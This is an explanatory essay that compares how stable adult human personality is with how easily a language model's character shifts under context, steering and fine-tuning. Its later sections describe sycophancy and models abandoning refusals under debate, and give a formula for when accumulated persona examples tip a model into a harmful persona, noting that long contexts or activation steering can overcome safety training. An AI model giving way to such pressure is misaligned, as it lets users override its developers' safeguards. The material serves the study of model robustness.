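# How stable is adult personality, and how easily can a language model's character be changed?

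## What does it mean for a character to be stable?

In psychology, personality means the lasting ways people differ in how they think, feel and act. It changes slowly in adults. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, also have something that users readily call a character. For example, one model may be chatty and quick to agree, while another is dry. That character can shift within a single long conversation, and anyone who can retrain the model can change it more lastingly.

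Psychologists think human personality is stable partly because people commit to an identity, dislike contradicting themselves and avoid unwelcome information. Whether language models have anything with the same protective effect matters for safety, because developers want a model that users cannot easily talk out of behaving well, but they also want to be able to correct a model that has turned out badly. However, "stable" can mean several things, and a person or a model can be stable in one sense but not in another.

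### Stability in people

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. A talkative person can be quiet at one dinner, so the trait shows only in their average behavior over many dinners. Most research measures traits on five scales, called the Big Five. Extraversion is how talkative, assertive and energetic someone is; agreeableness is how cooperative and trusting they are; conscientiousness is how orderly and dependable they are; neuroticism is how prone they are to worry and low mood; and openness is how curious and imaginative they are. People usually rate how well each statement in a list describes them, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait.

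Suppose researchers give the same thousand people the same personality questionnaire at thirty and again at fifty. The correlation between the two sets of scores measures what psychologists call rank-order stability. A correlation near 1 for conscientiousness means that the most conscientious people at thirty are still the most conscientious at fifty, and a correlation near 0 means that the early ranking doesn't help predict the later one. The researchers can also measure mean-level change, which is how much the group's average rose or fell. The average can rise without changing the ranking, as when everyone gains one point, and the ranking can change without moving the average if some people's gains offset other people's losses. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, which followed college students for two and a half years, found no overall change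 in average trait levels, while rank-order stability increased from one wave of testing to the next.

Headlines about personality often blur the difference between changes in people's average trait levels and changes in how people rank relative to each other. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, pooled eight long-running surveys and found that average trait levels change over a lifetime about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction do. This finding covers only mean-level change, so it doesn't show whether the people who were most anxious at twenty are still the most anxious at sixty.

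Neither measure shows how well someone's personality holds up when another person sets out to change it. Long-running surveys follow people through ordinary lives, in which few of them face a sustained attempt of this kind. To measure resistance to deliberate pressure, researchers have to apply the pressure and then record its effect. Such work on traits is fairly new, though *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* cites a review of 207 clinical studies in which neuroticism fell and extraversion rose, with marked changes once treatment had lasted more than four weeks. Resistance to deliberate pressure is the kind of stability that matters most for a comparison with models, because in the typical model experiment someone writes an argument, a role or a set of training examples meant to change the model, then records how much it changes.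 A model's shift over one afternoon therefore measures something different from a person's twenty-year correlation.

### How a model gets its character

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and running again. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what the function does, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during conversations, however many people the model talks with.

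Before training, a model's weights are random. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large amount of text through the model, much of it from the internet, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. To predict the writing of a physicist, a sulking teenager and a con man well, the model has to learn something about how each of them writes. A model fresh from pretraining can therefore continue text in many voices and has no settled voice of its own. A persona is any character that a model can be brought to play.

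Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. It either changes the existing weights or keeps them fixed and adds a small number of new ones. The model is trained on example replies or with scores that reward better replies. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, and their customers then use it to specialise that assistant. Customers can do this through a paid service or, if the developer has published the weights, on their own machines.

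In character training, a developer fine-tunes a model to give it a chosen character. The developer might write down the dispositions it wants, such as curiosity or candour, generate replies that fit the description, and train the model on them. The resulting default character consists of the dispositions, stated values and manner that the model shows across conversations when nobody has requested anything else. This default is a persona that training has made much more likely than others. The model can still adopt other personas, for example when a user asks it to talk like a pirate.

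The context window is the text that a model can use to produce its next word. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any pasted documents. Text in the window can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if the window contains three rude replies, the model is more likely to make the fourth one rude.

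### The default character and the character in one conversation

A model's character can thus be stable or unstable at two levels, in the weights and within a conversation. The weights hold the default character, which is present at the start of every new conversation and lasts until someone retrains the model or the developer replaces it. Within a conversation, the character starts from that default, plus any instructions in the context window, and can drift as text accumulates. This drift usually disappears when the conversation ends, but some chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and place them in the window of later ones, so a shift can carry over even though no weight has changed. People have no such division, because a conversation leaves its traces in the same brain that holds the personality.

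An experiment by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, shows how much the division matters. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions regarding a specific task, then had them do it, either in the same conversation or in a fresh one. The tasks covered risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. For sycophancy, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.47 in the same conversation and at −0.07 across separate ones. A model's sycophantic behaviour in one setting was also almost uncorrelated with its sycophantic behaviour in the other (−0.02). For implicit bias, the correlation between behaviour in the two settings was 0.98. This suggests, as they also interpret it, that training had fixed the bias in the weights, while sycophancy depended on what was in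 the context window. Honesty fell in between. On this evidence, how stable a model is depends on the behaviour being measured.

### Traits, beliefs and counterparts

A trait, such as worrying easily, is different from a belief, such as thinking that a carbon tax would work. A person can drop that belief without becoming any less anxious or kind. Psychologists study traits and beliefs in largely separate literatures, and *Attitude Strength* (2023) reviews the research on what makes attitudes durable and influential.

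The distinction between beliefs and character matters because much of the evidence on models concerns beliefs, which are easy to measure. Researchers ask a model for its view, fill its context window with reading material or arguments, and ask again. They record a stated belief, meaning the answer the model gives when asked for its view, whatever may lie behind it. Large shifts in stated beliefs over long contexts are evidence that text can change a model's answers, but weaker evidence about its honesty, warmth or caution, which need to be measured separately. Still, a tendency to give way under argument is itself a disposition, so experiments on beliefs also test character indirectly.

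A counterpart is a process in a model that has the same effect as a human mechanism, whether or not it works or feels the same. For example, a person may stick to an earlier statement because contradicting it would be uncomfortable, while a model may stick to one because the statement is in its context window and makes agreeing text more probable. If both produce consistency, they are counterparts, but this doesn't settle whether the model experiences anything. Researchers who borrow human scales often make a similar distinction. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) took questionnaire items about what people do when they are upset and rewrote them as advice that a model might give to an upset person. They explicitly set aside the question of sentience.

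### Why questionnaires are weak evidence about models

The easiest way to measure a model's character is to give it a personality questionnaire. Models answer fluently and their profiles look coherent, but problems appear when somebody changes the questionnaire slightly or checks the answers against the model's behaviour.

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested more than two dozen models on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They shuffled the items into 250 random orders and, separately, used 100 rewordings of each item. In most runs they set the models to always pick the most likely word, which removes nearly all the randomness from the output. Larger models answered more consistently, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same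 item had a standard deviation of over 0.3 on a five-point scale. For models above 50 billion parameters, rewording produced more variation than shuffling alone. Items rewritten to suit a chatbot, such as "Focuses on negative aspects" in place of "Is depressed, blue", were answered no more consistently than the originals. The order of the items mattered only when the model's earlier answers stayed in the context window, so the scores partly reflected the conversation rather than the model's default character.

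A variation of 0.3 of a point is modest, and Tosato and colleagues did not shuffle the items for a human comparison group. *CAPE* (2025) cites earlier work in which item order made little difference to people's scores. In its own tests of older models, order also had little effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it shifted the scores of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B considerably. Some models therefore seem more sensitive to order than others. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural basis for consistent behaviour, but questionnaire answers are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

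A steady questionnaire score can mislead too. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play a person with strong, moderate or slight signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and gave a control group no persona. They used a clinical scale with two matching forms, one for the person and one for an observer, each scored from 0 to 36. In each of 1,370 conversations, a model talked for 18 turns with a deliberately bland partner. After turns 6, 12 and 18, it filled in the self-report, and three rater models scored the transcript so far.

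| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signs | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate signs | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Slight signs | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed, but the behaviour they were supposed to describe faded. It faded most in GPT-5.1, where the rating for the strong persona dropped by 5.5 points, and least in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it dropped by 1.6. The self-reports probably stayed steady because the model still had the persona description whenever it filled in the form. The bottom row may be more informative, since it shows that models with no persona gave themselves a middling ADHD score even though the raters saw almost no sign of it.

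The fading is less certain than the table suggests. Five psychologists agreed closely with the model raters, but they rated 20 short narratives from a separate single-turn experiment, not the long conversations where the decline appeared. The model raters also agreed with one another less as the transcripts grew, and Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues concede that the conversations may have moved on to topics where ADHD does not show. If the decline is real, the assigned persona lost stability, and perhaps the default character is strong, since the ratings moved toward those of a model with no persona.

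Other comparisons of self-report with behaviour give similar results. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that all 25 models they tested rated themselves in the lower half of an impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in dilemmas on which people were divided. The mismatch between self-report and behaviour is partly due to the use of the Big Five, whose broad traits also predict particular acts poorly in people. Kocielnik and colleagues say those correlations usually reach at most about 0.20. In their own experiment, the best Big Five correlations for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty were only 0.06 to 0.07, even within one conversation.

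*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire profiles of eight open models with the probabilities that the same models assigned to various replies to real users' questions. Two Big Five questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.11 with the reply probabilities. Among people, questionnaire profiles did help to predict which of those replies a person would identify with, so the questionnaires themselves cannot fully explain the mismatch in models. Song and colleagues attribute part of it to the wording of the items, which reveals the trait being measured, so a model can recognise the trait and give the approved answer. When they disguised the items, the models' answers became less consistent.

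A model's character can still be stable when a questionnaire measures it poorly. Taubenfeld and colleagues also sampled each model's advice 20 times per dilemma. Even on dilemmas where people split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation more than 90% of the time on average. Its behavior was highly consistent, even though its description of itself predicted that behavior poorly.

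## How stable is adult personality, and what changes it?

Adults keep most of their standing on a trait for several years and lose much of it over several decades. The largest collection of evidence, the 2022 meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change*, pooled rank-order correlations from 189 samples with a total of 178,503 people, all in studies published since 2005. Stability rose through early life, levelled off in young adulthood and hardly increased after age 25.

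An older meta-analysis found that stability levels off much later. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, gathered 3,217 correlations from 152 studies and adjusted them to a gap of 6.7 years between tests. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. The newer estimate probably deserves more weight, because many of the earlier studies were small and used questionnaires that only loosely matched the Big Five.

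Much of this research has followed well-educated white Americans and Western Europeans. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, instead followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults, who took the same questionnaire up to six times in 12 years. The correlations between their scores over time ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, so high adult stability doesn't seem to be limited to the groups usually studied.

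Researchers still disagree about whether stability falls again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) used two national surveys, one of 15,465 people in Australia and one of 21,777 in Germany, each with four rounds of personality testing. In Australia, stability clearly declined after 50. The German results were more mixed but also suggested a decline. Changes in health accounted for the decline, which may explain why other studies have missed it. If sick people drop out of a survey, or researchers exclude anyone with missing answers, those who remain are the people whose health, and therefore personality ranking, changed least.

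### What a correlation of 0.6 means

Correlations between adults' personality scores taken ten years apart mostly fall between 0.4 and 0.6. If the conscientiousness scores of 1,000 people follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6 over ten years, about 99 of the 200 people who start in the top fifth are still there at the end. About 168 of the 200 are still above average, and only four or five have dropped into the bottom fifth.

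The 200 start, on average, 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the mean of the whole group. Ten years later they average 0.84 above it, because a correlation of 0.6 means that 60% of the original distance remains on average. A very conscientious person therefore has about an even chance of staying in the top fifth and very little chance of becoming one of the least conscientious. Some of this movement is error in the questionnaire scores, not real change, since the top fifth on any one day includes people who scored high partly by luck.

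Over longer periods the correlation keeps falling, though apparently not to zero. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers 1,795 Americans gave in high school with their answers 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after a correction for measurement error. At 0.23, about 30% of the people in the top fifth would still be there 50 years later, compared with 20% if the early score predicted nothing.

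Damian and colleagues found more stability than a constant rate of loss would predict, even though their participants started as teenagers, when rankings are still shifting a lot. Replication Index's *Personality Over Time* (2021) estimates from a set of early studies that the correlation is 0.96 over one year, which implies about 0.65 over ten years and, if the loss continued at the same rate, about 0.13 over fifty. The simplest explanation for the higher figure Damian and colleagues found is that part of each trait lasts for life while the rest gradually changes.

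*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) found little sign of stability in Scots whose teachers had rated them on six characteristics at about 14. When 174 of them rated themselves at 77, the teachers' ratings barely predicted the self-ratings. However, as Damian and colleagues point out, each characteristic was measured with a single question, and the rater had changed from a teacher to the person concerned. Either problem would lower the correlation, so the study is only weak evidence that personality doesn't last.

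Damian and colleagues also measured absolute change, which averaged half a standard deviation over fifty years, mostly towards greater maturity. Earlier work had put the change over ten years at a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. If each person had a set point that pulled them back after every change, they should change no more in fifty years than in ten. Some change had therefore accumulated, although less than the full standard deviation that earlier estimates implied for conscientiousness and emotional stability. On any one trait, 20% to 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain.

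### Why traits hold steady

Twin studies can separate the effect of genes from that of everything else. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that differ between people. If one twin's anxiety at 30 predicts the other twin's anxiety at 40 much better for identical twins than for fraternal ones, genes are probably helping to keep anxiety steady.

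Briley and Tucker-Drob (2014), in *Genetic and Environmental Continuity in Personality Development*, pooled 24 studies with 21,057 pairs of siblings. In adults, the correlation between personality tests taken about five and a half years apart levelled off at 0.71. Of that 0.71, about 0.38 came from genes and about 0.33 from the environment. Genes explained only around 40% of the differences among adults, but they added so much to stability because genetic influences hardly changed after about age 30.

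The genetic contribution had reached its adult level by age eight. The environmental contribution started near zero in early childhood and reached 0.17 at 15, 0.25 at 30 and 0.31 at 60. So personality becomes more stable with age because the effects of people's environments become larger and last longer.

The twin data support the view of psychologists such as Brent Roberts that stability rises because adult roles expose people to the same demands year after year. Genes still account for about half of the stability that adults end up with. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, two psychologists who did much to establish the Big Five, have argued instead that traits develop much as height does. Children need food to grow, but their genes largely set the course, and people seldom change places in the height ranking after adolescence. On this view, genes should also account for the rise in stability.

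"Environment" here covers everything that DNA does not explain. That includes a long marriage, and it may also include commitment to an identity, the wish to be consistent and the avoidance of unwelcome information. Twin studies cannot show which of these matters. They can also attribute to genes an effect that works through a person's surroundings. If a sociable child seeks out parties because of inherited tendencies, and the parties keep the child sociable, a standard twin analysis counts the result as genetic.

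People seem to choose surroundings that suit them. Noba's *Personality Stability and Change*, a teaching text, lists four processes that keep personality stable: attraction, selection, manipulation and attrition. For example, an orderly person might be drawn to accountancy (attraction), get hired for being orderly (selection) and then reorganise the office (manipulation), while someone who hates the work leaves (attrition).

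Denissen, Ulferts and colleagues (2014), in *Longitudinal transactions between personality and occupational roles*, used five years of German survey data to test whether personality affects which jobs people take and whether jobs change personality. Among 640 people starting their first job and 2,854 changing jobs, personality helped to predict the demands of the new job. Among 4,137 people who kept the same job, there was more evidence of the job shaping personality. A study of Swedish twins, *Person-Environment Transaction Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, gives more limited support. Exchanges between people and their surroundings explained part of the stability of neuroticism and openness in middle age, and of neuroticism and extraversion in late adulthood.

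Much of the stability of adult personality therefore depends on people being free to choose their jobs, friends and homes. Someone who loses that freedom could be easier to change than the long-running surveys suggest.

### Treatment and deliberate change

Adult traits are stable, but treatment can change them faster than ordinary life does. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts et al., 2017), the main evidence for this, pooled 207 studies and found that neuroticism falls during treatment. The studies followed 20,024 people with an average age of 36, according to Healio (2017). Traits shifted by about 0.37 of a standard deviation over an average of 24 weeks. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group past about 64% of the group's original scores.

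Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, patients in treatment for substance use changed least, and the type of therapy made little difference. Roberts said in a University of Illinois press release, republished by Medical Xpress (2017), that about three months of treatment raised emotional stability by half as much as adult life normally does.

One objection is that treatment may improve mood without changing the trait. A depressed person will describe themselves as a worrier, and will stop when the depression passes. Roberts writes that the ideal test would track mood and traits together to see whether changes in mood explain the changes in traits, but too few of the studies had done this. However, the changes also appeared in interventions for people who weren't patients, and they seemed to last in about 50 studies with long follow-ups. Mood probably explains some of the 0.37, but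 probably not all of it. Even the full 0.37 is a moderate shift. "You're not taking an introvert and making them into an extravert," Roberts said in a press release quoted by Healio.

People can also change traits on purpose. *Volitional personality trait change* (2015) describes two 16-week experiments in which people who wanted more of a trait tended to report more of it by the end, along with more of the matching behaviour in daily life. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* describes a later trial, with 1,523 participants, of a three-month coaching programme delivered through a phone app called PEACH. The app's chatbot contacted people twice a day with small exercises, feedback and encouragement. Most participants wanted to be less prone to negative emotion, more conscientious or more extraverted, and those who received the coaching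 reported more change in their chosen trait than the comparison group did. Across several such programmes, the average shift at follow-up was again about 0.37 of a standard deviation, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.59.

These programmes rely heavily on what participants say about themselves. Someone who has spent three months trying to be more organised has a reason to report being organised. *Volitional Personality Development*, a review of the field, therefore calls for ratings by other people, measures of behaviour, longer follow-ups and control groups that also receive some kind of programme. Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues (2025), in *What explains personality change intervention effects?*, also raise the possibility that people can close the gap between their actual and ideal selves by accepting who they are, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that anyone's traits have changed.

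Therapy and coaching work with people who want to change, or at least to feel better, so their results are poor evidence of how well people resist changes they don't want.

### Life events and brain disease

Major life events change personality less than one might expect. The most consistent findings are modest effects in early adulthood. People tend to become less neurotic and more extraverted after entering their first romantic relationship. Those who move from school to college or work tend to become more agreeable, conscientious and open, and less neurotic. Having a first child has little measurable effect on the Big Five, and findings on trauma are inconsistent about the direction of change. Average effects may be small partly because the same event affects people differently, and opposite changes cancel out.

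Disease can change personality drastically, which life events seldom do. Frontotemporal dementia destroys nerve cells in the front and sides of the brain, often in people under 65. In its most common form, behaviour changes before memory does. A considerate person may become cold, tactless or impulsive and see nothing wrong. Miller, Seeley and colleagues (2001), in *Neuroanatomy of the self*, reviewed 72 patients and found seven with a dramatic change in who they seemed to be, including their politics, religion or style of dress. In six of the seven, the damage was concentrated in the right frontal lobe.

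These seven cases show that lifelong values and habits depend on brain tissue, and that decades of practice do not protect them once that tissue is lost. Seven patients are too few to locate the self in one part of the brain. Such damage is the closest human parallel to changing a model's weights, although the disease destroys cells indiscriminately, while a person who fine-tunes a model can aim for a particular result.

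### How far persuasion moves beliefs

Beliefs can change in minutes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and their evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against that evidence. A control group discussed something unrelated with the model. The debate reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up unsure or unconvinced, but most still leaned towards the theory.

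A model can persuade people this way even when it is wrong. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, although a later corrective conversation undid the new belief.

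The effects do not always last so well. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. When the researchers contacted some of the participants again a month later, a little over a third of the initial shift in political opinion remained. The conspiracy result may be unusually durable because the model answered each believer's own evidence, whereas people hear new arguments about politics every week.

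A 20% drop in one belief can't be compared exactly with a change of a third of a standard deviation in a trait, because they have no common scale. But the trait change took much more effort, requiring months of treatment rather than one short conversation. Beliefs probably move more easily because a single fact can count against a belief, while a trait is an average over thousands of situations.

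### Prisoners under pressure

During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried to convert American prisoners to communism. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed prisoners when they were released and described the methods in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). Guards removed leaders, broke up groups of friends and held back letters from home. Prisoners had to attend lectures and criticise themselves in front of others, and those who cooperated got better treatment. The captors had taken away most of what normally keeps an adult steady, including the freedom to choose whom they spent time with.

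Many prisoners cooperated in some way, but Schein found few real converts. Of the several thousand Americans who survived the camps, 21 refused to go home, and most of those later left China.

For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong who had been through thought reform in China. Many of the Westerners had spent years in Chinese prisons, where interrogators kept them awake and in chains and cellmates denounced them until they confessed. Some came out repeating their captors' views with apparent sincerity, but only a handful seemed to be lasting converts. When Lifton followed up some of the Westerners a few years later, most had moved further away from what they had learned in prison, though several were still troubled by guilt and fear.

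These interviews fit the idea that people's surroundings keep them from changing. The new beliefs lasted while the captors controlled everything the prisoners heard, and mostly faded once the prisoners returned to friends, newspapers and ordinary work. But the evidence is thin, because neither Schein nor Lifton had measured anyone's personality before capture, and returning prisoners had good reason to deny having been converted. Lifton's Chinese participants had also left for Hong Kong, so he could not interview those who stayed, who were the most likely to have been persuaded.

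## How far can text in the context window change a model?

A language model has only its weights and the text in its context window to go on, so someone typing to it starts with much of the control over information that Chinese interrogators needed prisons to get. That text can change the model's answers a great deal. In one experiment, ten rounds of debate reversed more than half of GPT-5's answers to contested moral and safety questions, though other models changed much less and some of the measured change was probably noise. The change also lasts only as long as the text stays in the window.

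### Text as evidence about who is speaking

Three rude replies in the context window make a fourth more likely because they are evidence about who is speaking. The helpful assistant is by far the most likely speaker before there is any text, but evidence for a different speaker still lowers that probability.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula. They compare two possibilities, that the speaker is a particular persona (a narcissist, say) or that it isn't. In probability theory, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two such possibilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives:

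log odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, or how strongly the model favours the persona before it has read any context. If training has discouraged the persona, b is well below zero. N is the number of examples in the window that show the persona, and γ sets their weight. The constant α, between 0 and 1, makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. Bigelow and colleagues included it because previous studies had found that extra context brings diminishing returns.

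The term a·m covers activation steering, in which researchers push the model's internal calculations, as it runs, in a direction associated with the persona. The strength of the push is m, and a measures how well it works. Someone who can only type can't do this, so m is 0 in an ordinary conversation.

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the log odds x into a probability. Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, −6 means about 0.25% and +6 about 99.75%. The curve is S-shaped, so the first examples hardly change the model's answers, then a few more change them quickly. The persona becomes more likely than not once the number of examples passes a tipping point of (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)). Work on many-shot jailbreaking had already shown in 2024 that a long enough context could overcome a model's safety training.

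Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B). Their five main personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Each question gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The context window held up to 128 earlier questions, each with the persona's answer. Half of the persona's answers were "yes" and half were "no", so a model couldn't match them just by repeating one word.

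They varied the number of examples and the strength of the steering, and averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples. They then fitted the formula's four constants to most of the data for each model and persona, and used the fitted formula to predict the rest. For Llama, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. Predicted and actual tipping points correlated at 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

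These are very close fits, but the test was fairly easy. Each time, the researchers held back the results from a few steering strengths and fitted the formula to the same persona's results at other strengths. The experiment therefore shows that the formula describes how examples and steering combine, but not that anyone could predict from a new persona's first few examples when the model will tip. It also measured only questionnaire answers, which are a poor guide to what models do elsewhere.

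The larger Llama 3.1 70B followed the same pattern but began to match the personas after only a few examples. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which makes them more useful but also easier to shift.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. With m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log odds are b plus the square root of the number of examples. The table compares a persona with b = −6 and one that training has discouraged more strongly, with b = −12.

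| Examples in the window | Probability of the persona, b = −6 | Probability of the persona, b = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 9 | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| 36 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 64 | 88% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 98% | 12% |
| 144 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 196 | 99.97% | 88% |

With b = −6 the model tips at 36 examples, and with b = −12 it tips at 144. The stronger training quadruples the number of examples needed, but the developer has to make the persona's starting odds about 400 times smaller. Someone who can steer the model can easily undo such training. Adding 3 to the log odds lowers the tipping point for b = −6 from 36 examples to 9.

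The formula gives a rough way to compare the human protections, although Bigelow and colleagues did not apply it to people. A strong identity commitment would make b more negative, because the person starts out further from the new character. Discounting unwelcome arguments would lower γ. Giving each example half the normal weight reduces γ to 0.5 and again raises the tipping point from 36 to 144. Selective exposure would reduce N. Someone who reads only one in four of the examples they come across would have to come across 144 to read 36.

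None of these protections stops the change. As long as α is below 1, the evidence term keeps growing, and enough one-sided text outweighs any prior odds. But context windows are finite, and real conversations are rarely so one-sided. When the examples are mixed, those that fit the default character count against the new persona, so a model's own ordinary replies should help to preserve its default character.

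The effect of one-sided text doesn't always build up as the formula predicts. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on computer code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. The history shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit built the histories from clear-cut cases, which may explain the small effect. If the code is bad, ten rejections in a row are little evidence that the reviewer is unusually harsh.

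A model's answers shifted about twice as much on items it was initially unsure about as on the rest. An S-shaped curve would produce this pattern, since the same push changes a probability most when it is near 50%.

### Debate, persuasion and reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied how the kinds of text found in ordinary use affect models' views. They asked a model for its view, had it debate or read, and then asked again. In the debates, two models from different companies started with opposing views and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's view using a set technique, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy.

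The debates and persuasion attempts covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests. In the reading tests, models summarised up to 80,000 words from each of 14 political works, such as Karl Marx's *Capital* and Roger Scruton's *Conservatism*. They answered 51 survey questions on topics like gun control and rent control before and after the reading.

Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour. In the debate and persuasion conditions, they described a situation and asked the model what it would do. In the reading condition, they gave the model a task and simple software tools. In one task, the model ran a border checkpoint and had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents. Another model then judged which political or moral position the choice implied.

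The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that switched sides. The persuasion columns are for arguments based on facts and data.

| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Persuasion: stated belief | Persuasion: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 72.7 | 43.3 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 27.2 | 37.8 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
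| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 changed its stated view most in the arguments, and Grok 4 changed most after reading. GPT-5 was easy to move with every technique, from 61% of answers for appeals to values up to 73% for facts. Claude Sonnet 4 moved less, partly because it often refused the safety requests and kept refusing. (GPT-5's reading figure may be a little high, since the paper's results for the 14 separate works average 10.4%.)

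The researchers chose questions on which models from different companies disagreed, and had models write dilemmas with no obviously right answer, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5 would give up half of everything it says it believes. A model is likely to be unsure about such questions, and changing its answer after hearing a good argument may be reasonable. Giving up a well-founded refusal would be more worrying, but the combined figures don't separate those cases from the others.

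The effect of length depended on the task. In the persuasion attempts, stated beliefs changed within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing up to the tenth round. For the reading task, Geng and colleagues compared 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from four of the works. The more the model read of the two conservative works, the more its answers shifted. The two progressive works had either an early effect or almost none.

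Conservative works also had larger effects overall. About half of Grok 4's answers changed after it read Scruton's *Conservatism* or *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy programme for an American conservative government, compared with 14% after Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex*. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models started out leaning progressive, so they could shift further in a conservative direction.

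The shift in Grok 4's answers did not seem to depend on the passages about the survey topics. When the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the most relevant sentences in three conservative works, the share of its answers to ten specially chosen questions that changed stayed between 83% and 90%. This fits the idea that the model infers a speaker's general outlook from the whole text and answers accordingly. The evidence is weak, though, because the test was small and DeepSeek's much smaller shifts did shrink as more sentences were blanked out.

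Stated beliefs and behaviour often changed by different amounts. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 switched 25% of its stated views but 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 switched more views than actions. In an AIhub article, *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng concludes from such gaps that a model can deny that its position has changed and still make different choices. Developers who only ask a model for its opinions could therefore miss changes in its behaviour.

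### How much of the change is noise?

A model may answer the same question differently the second time even if nothing has happened in between, because it picks its words partly at random. To find out how many of the switched answers were due to the reading or debate, researchers would need to also ask each question twice without adding any text. Geng and colleagues don't report such a control. They test whether the rate of switched answers after reading is above zero, but random switching alone would put it above zero.

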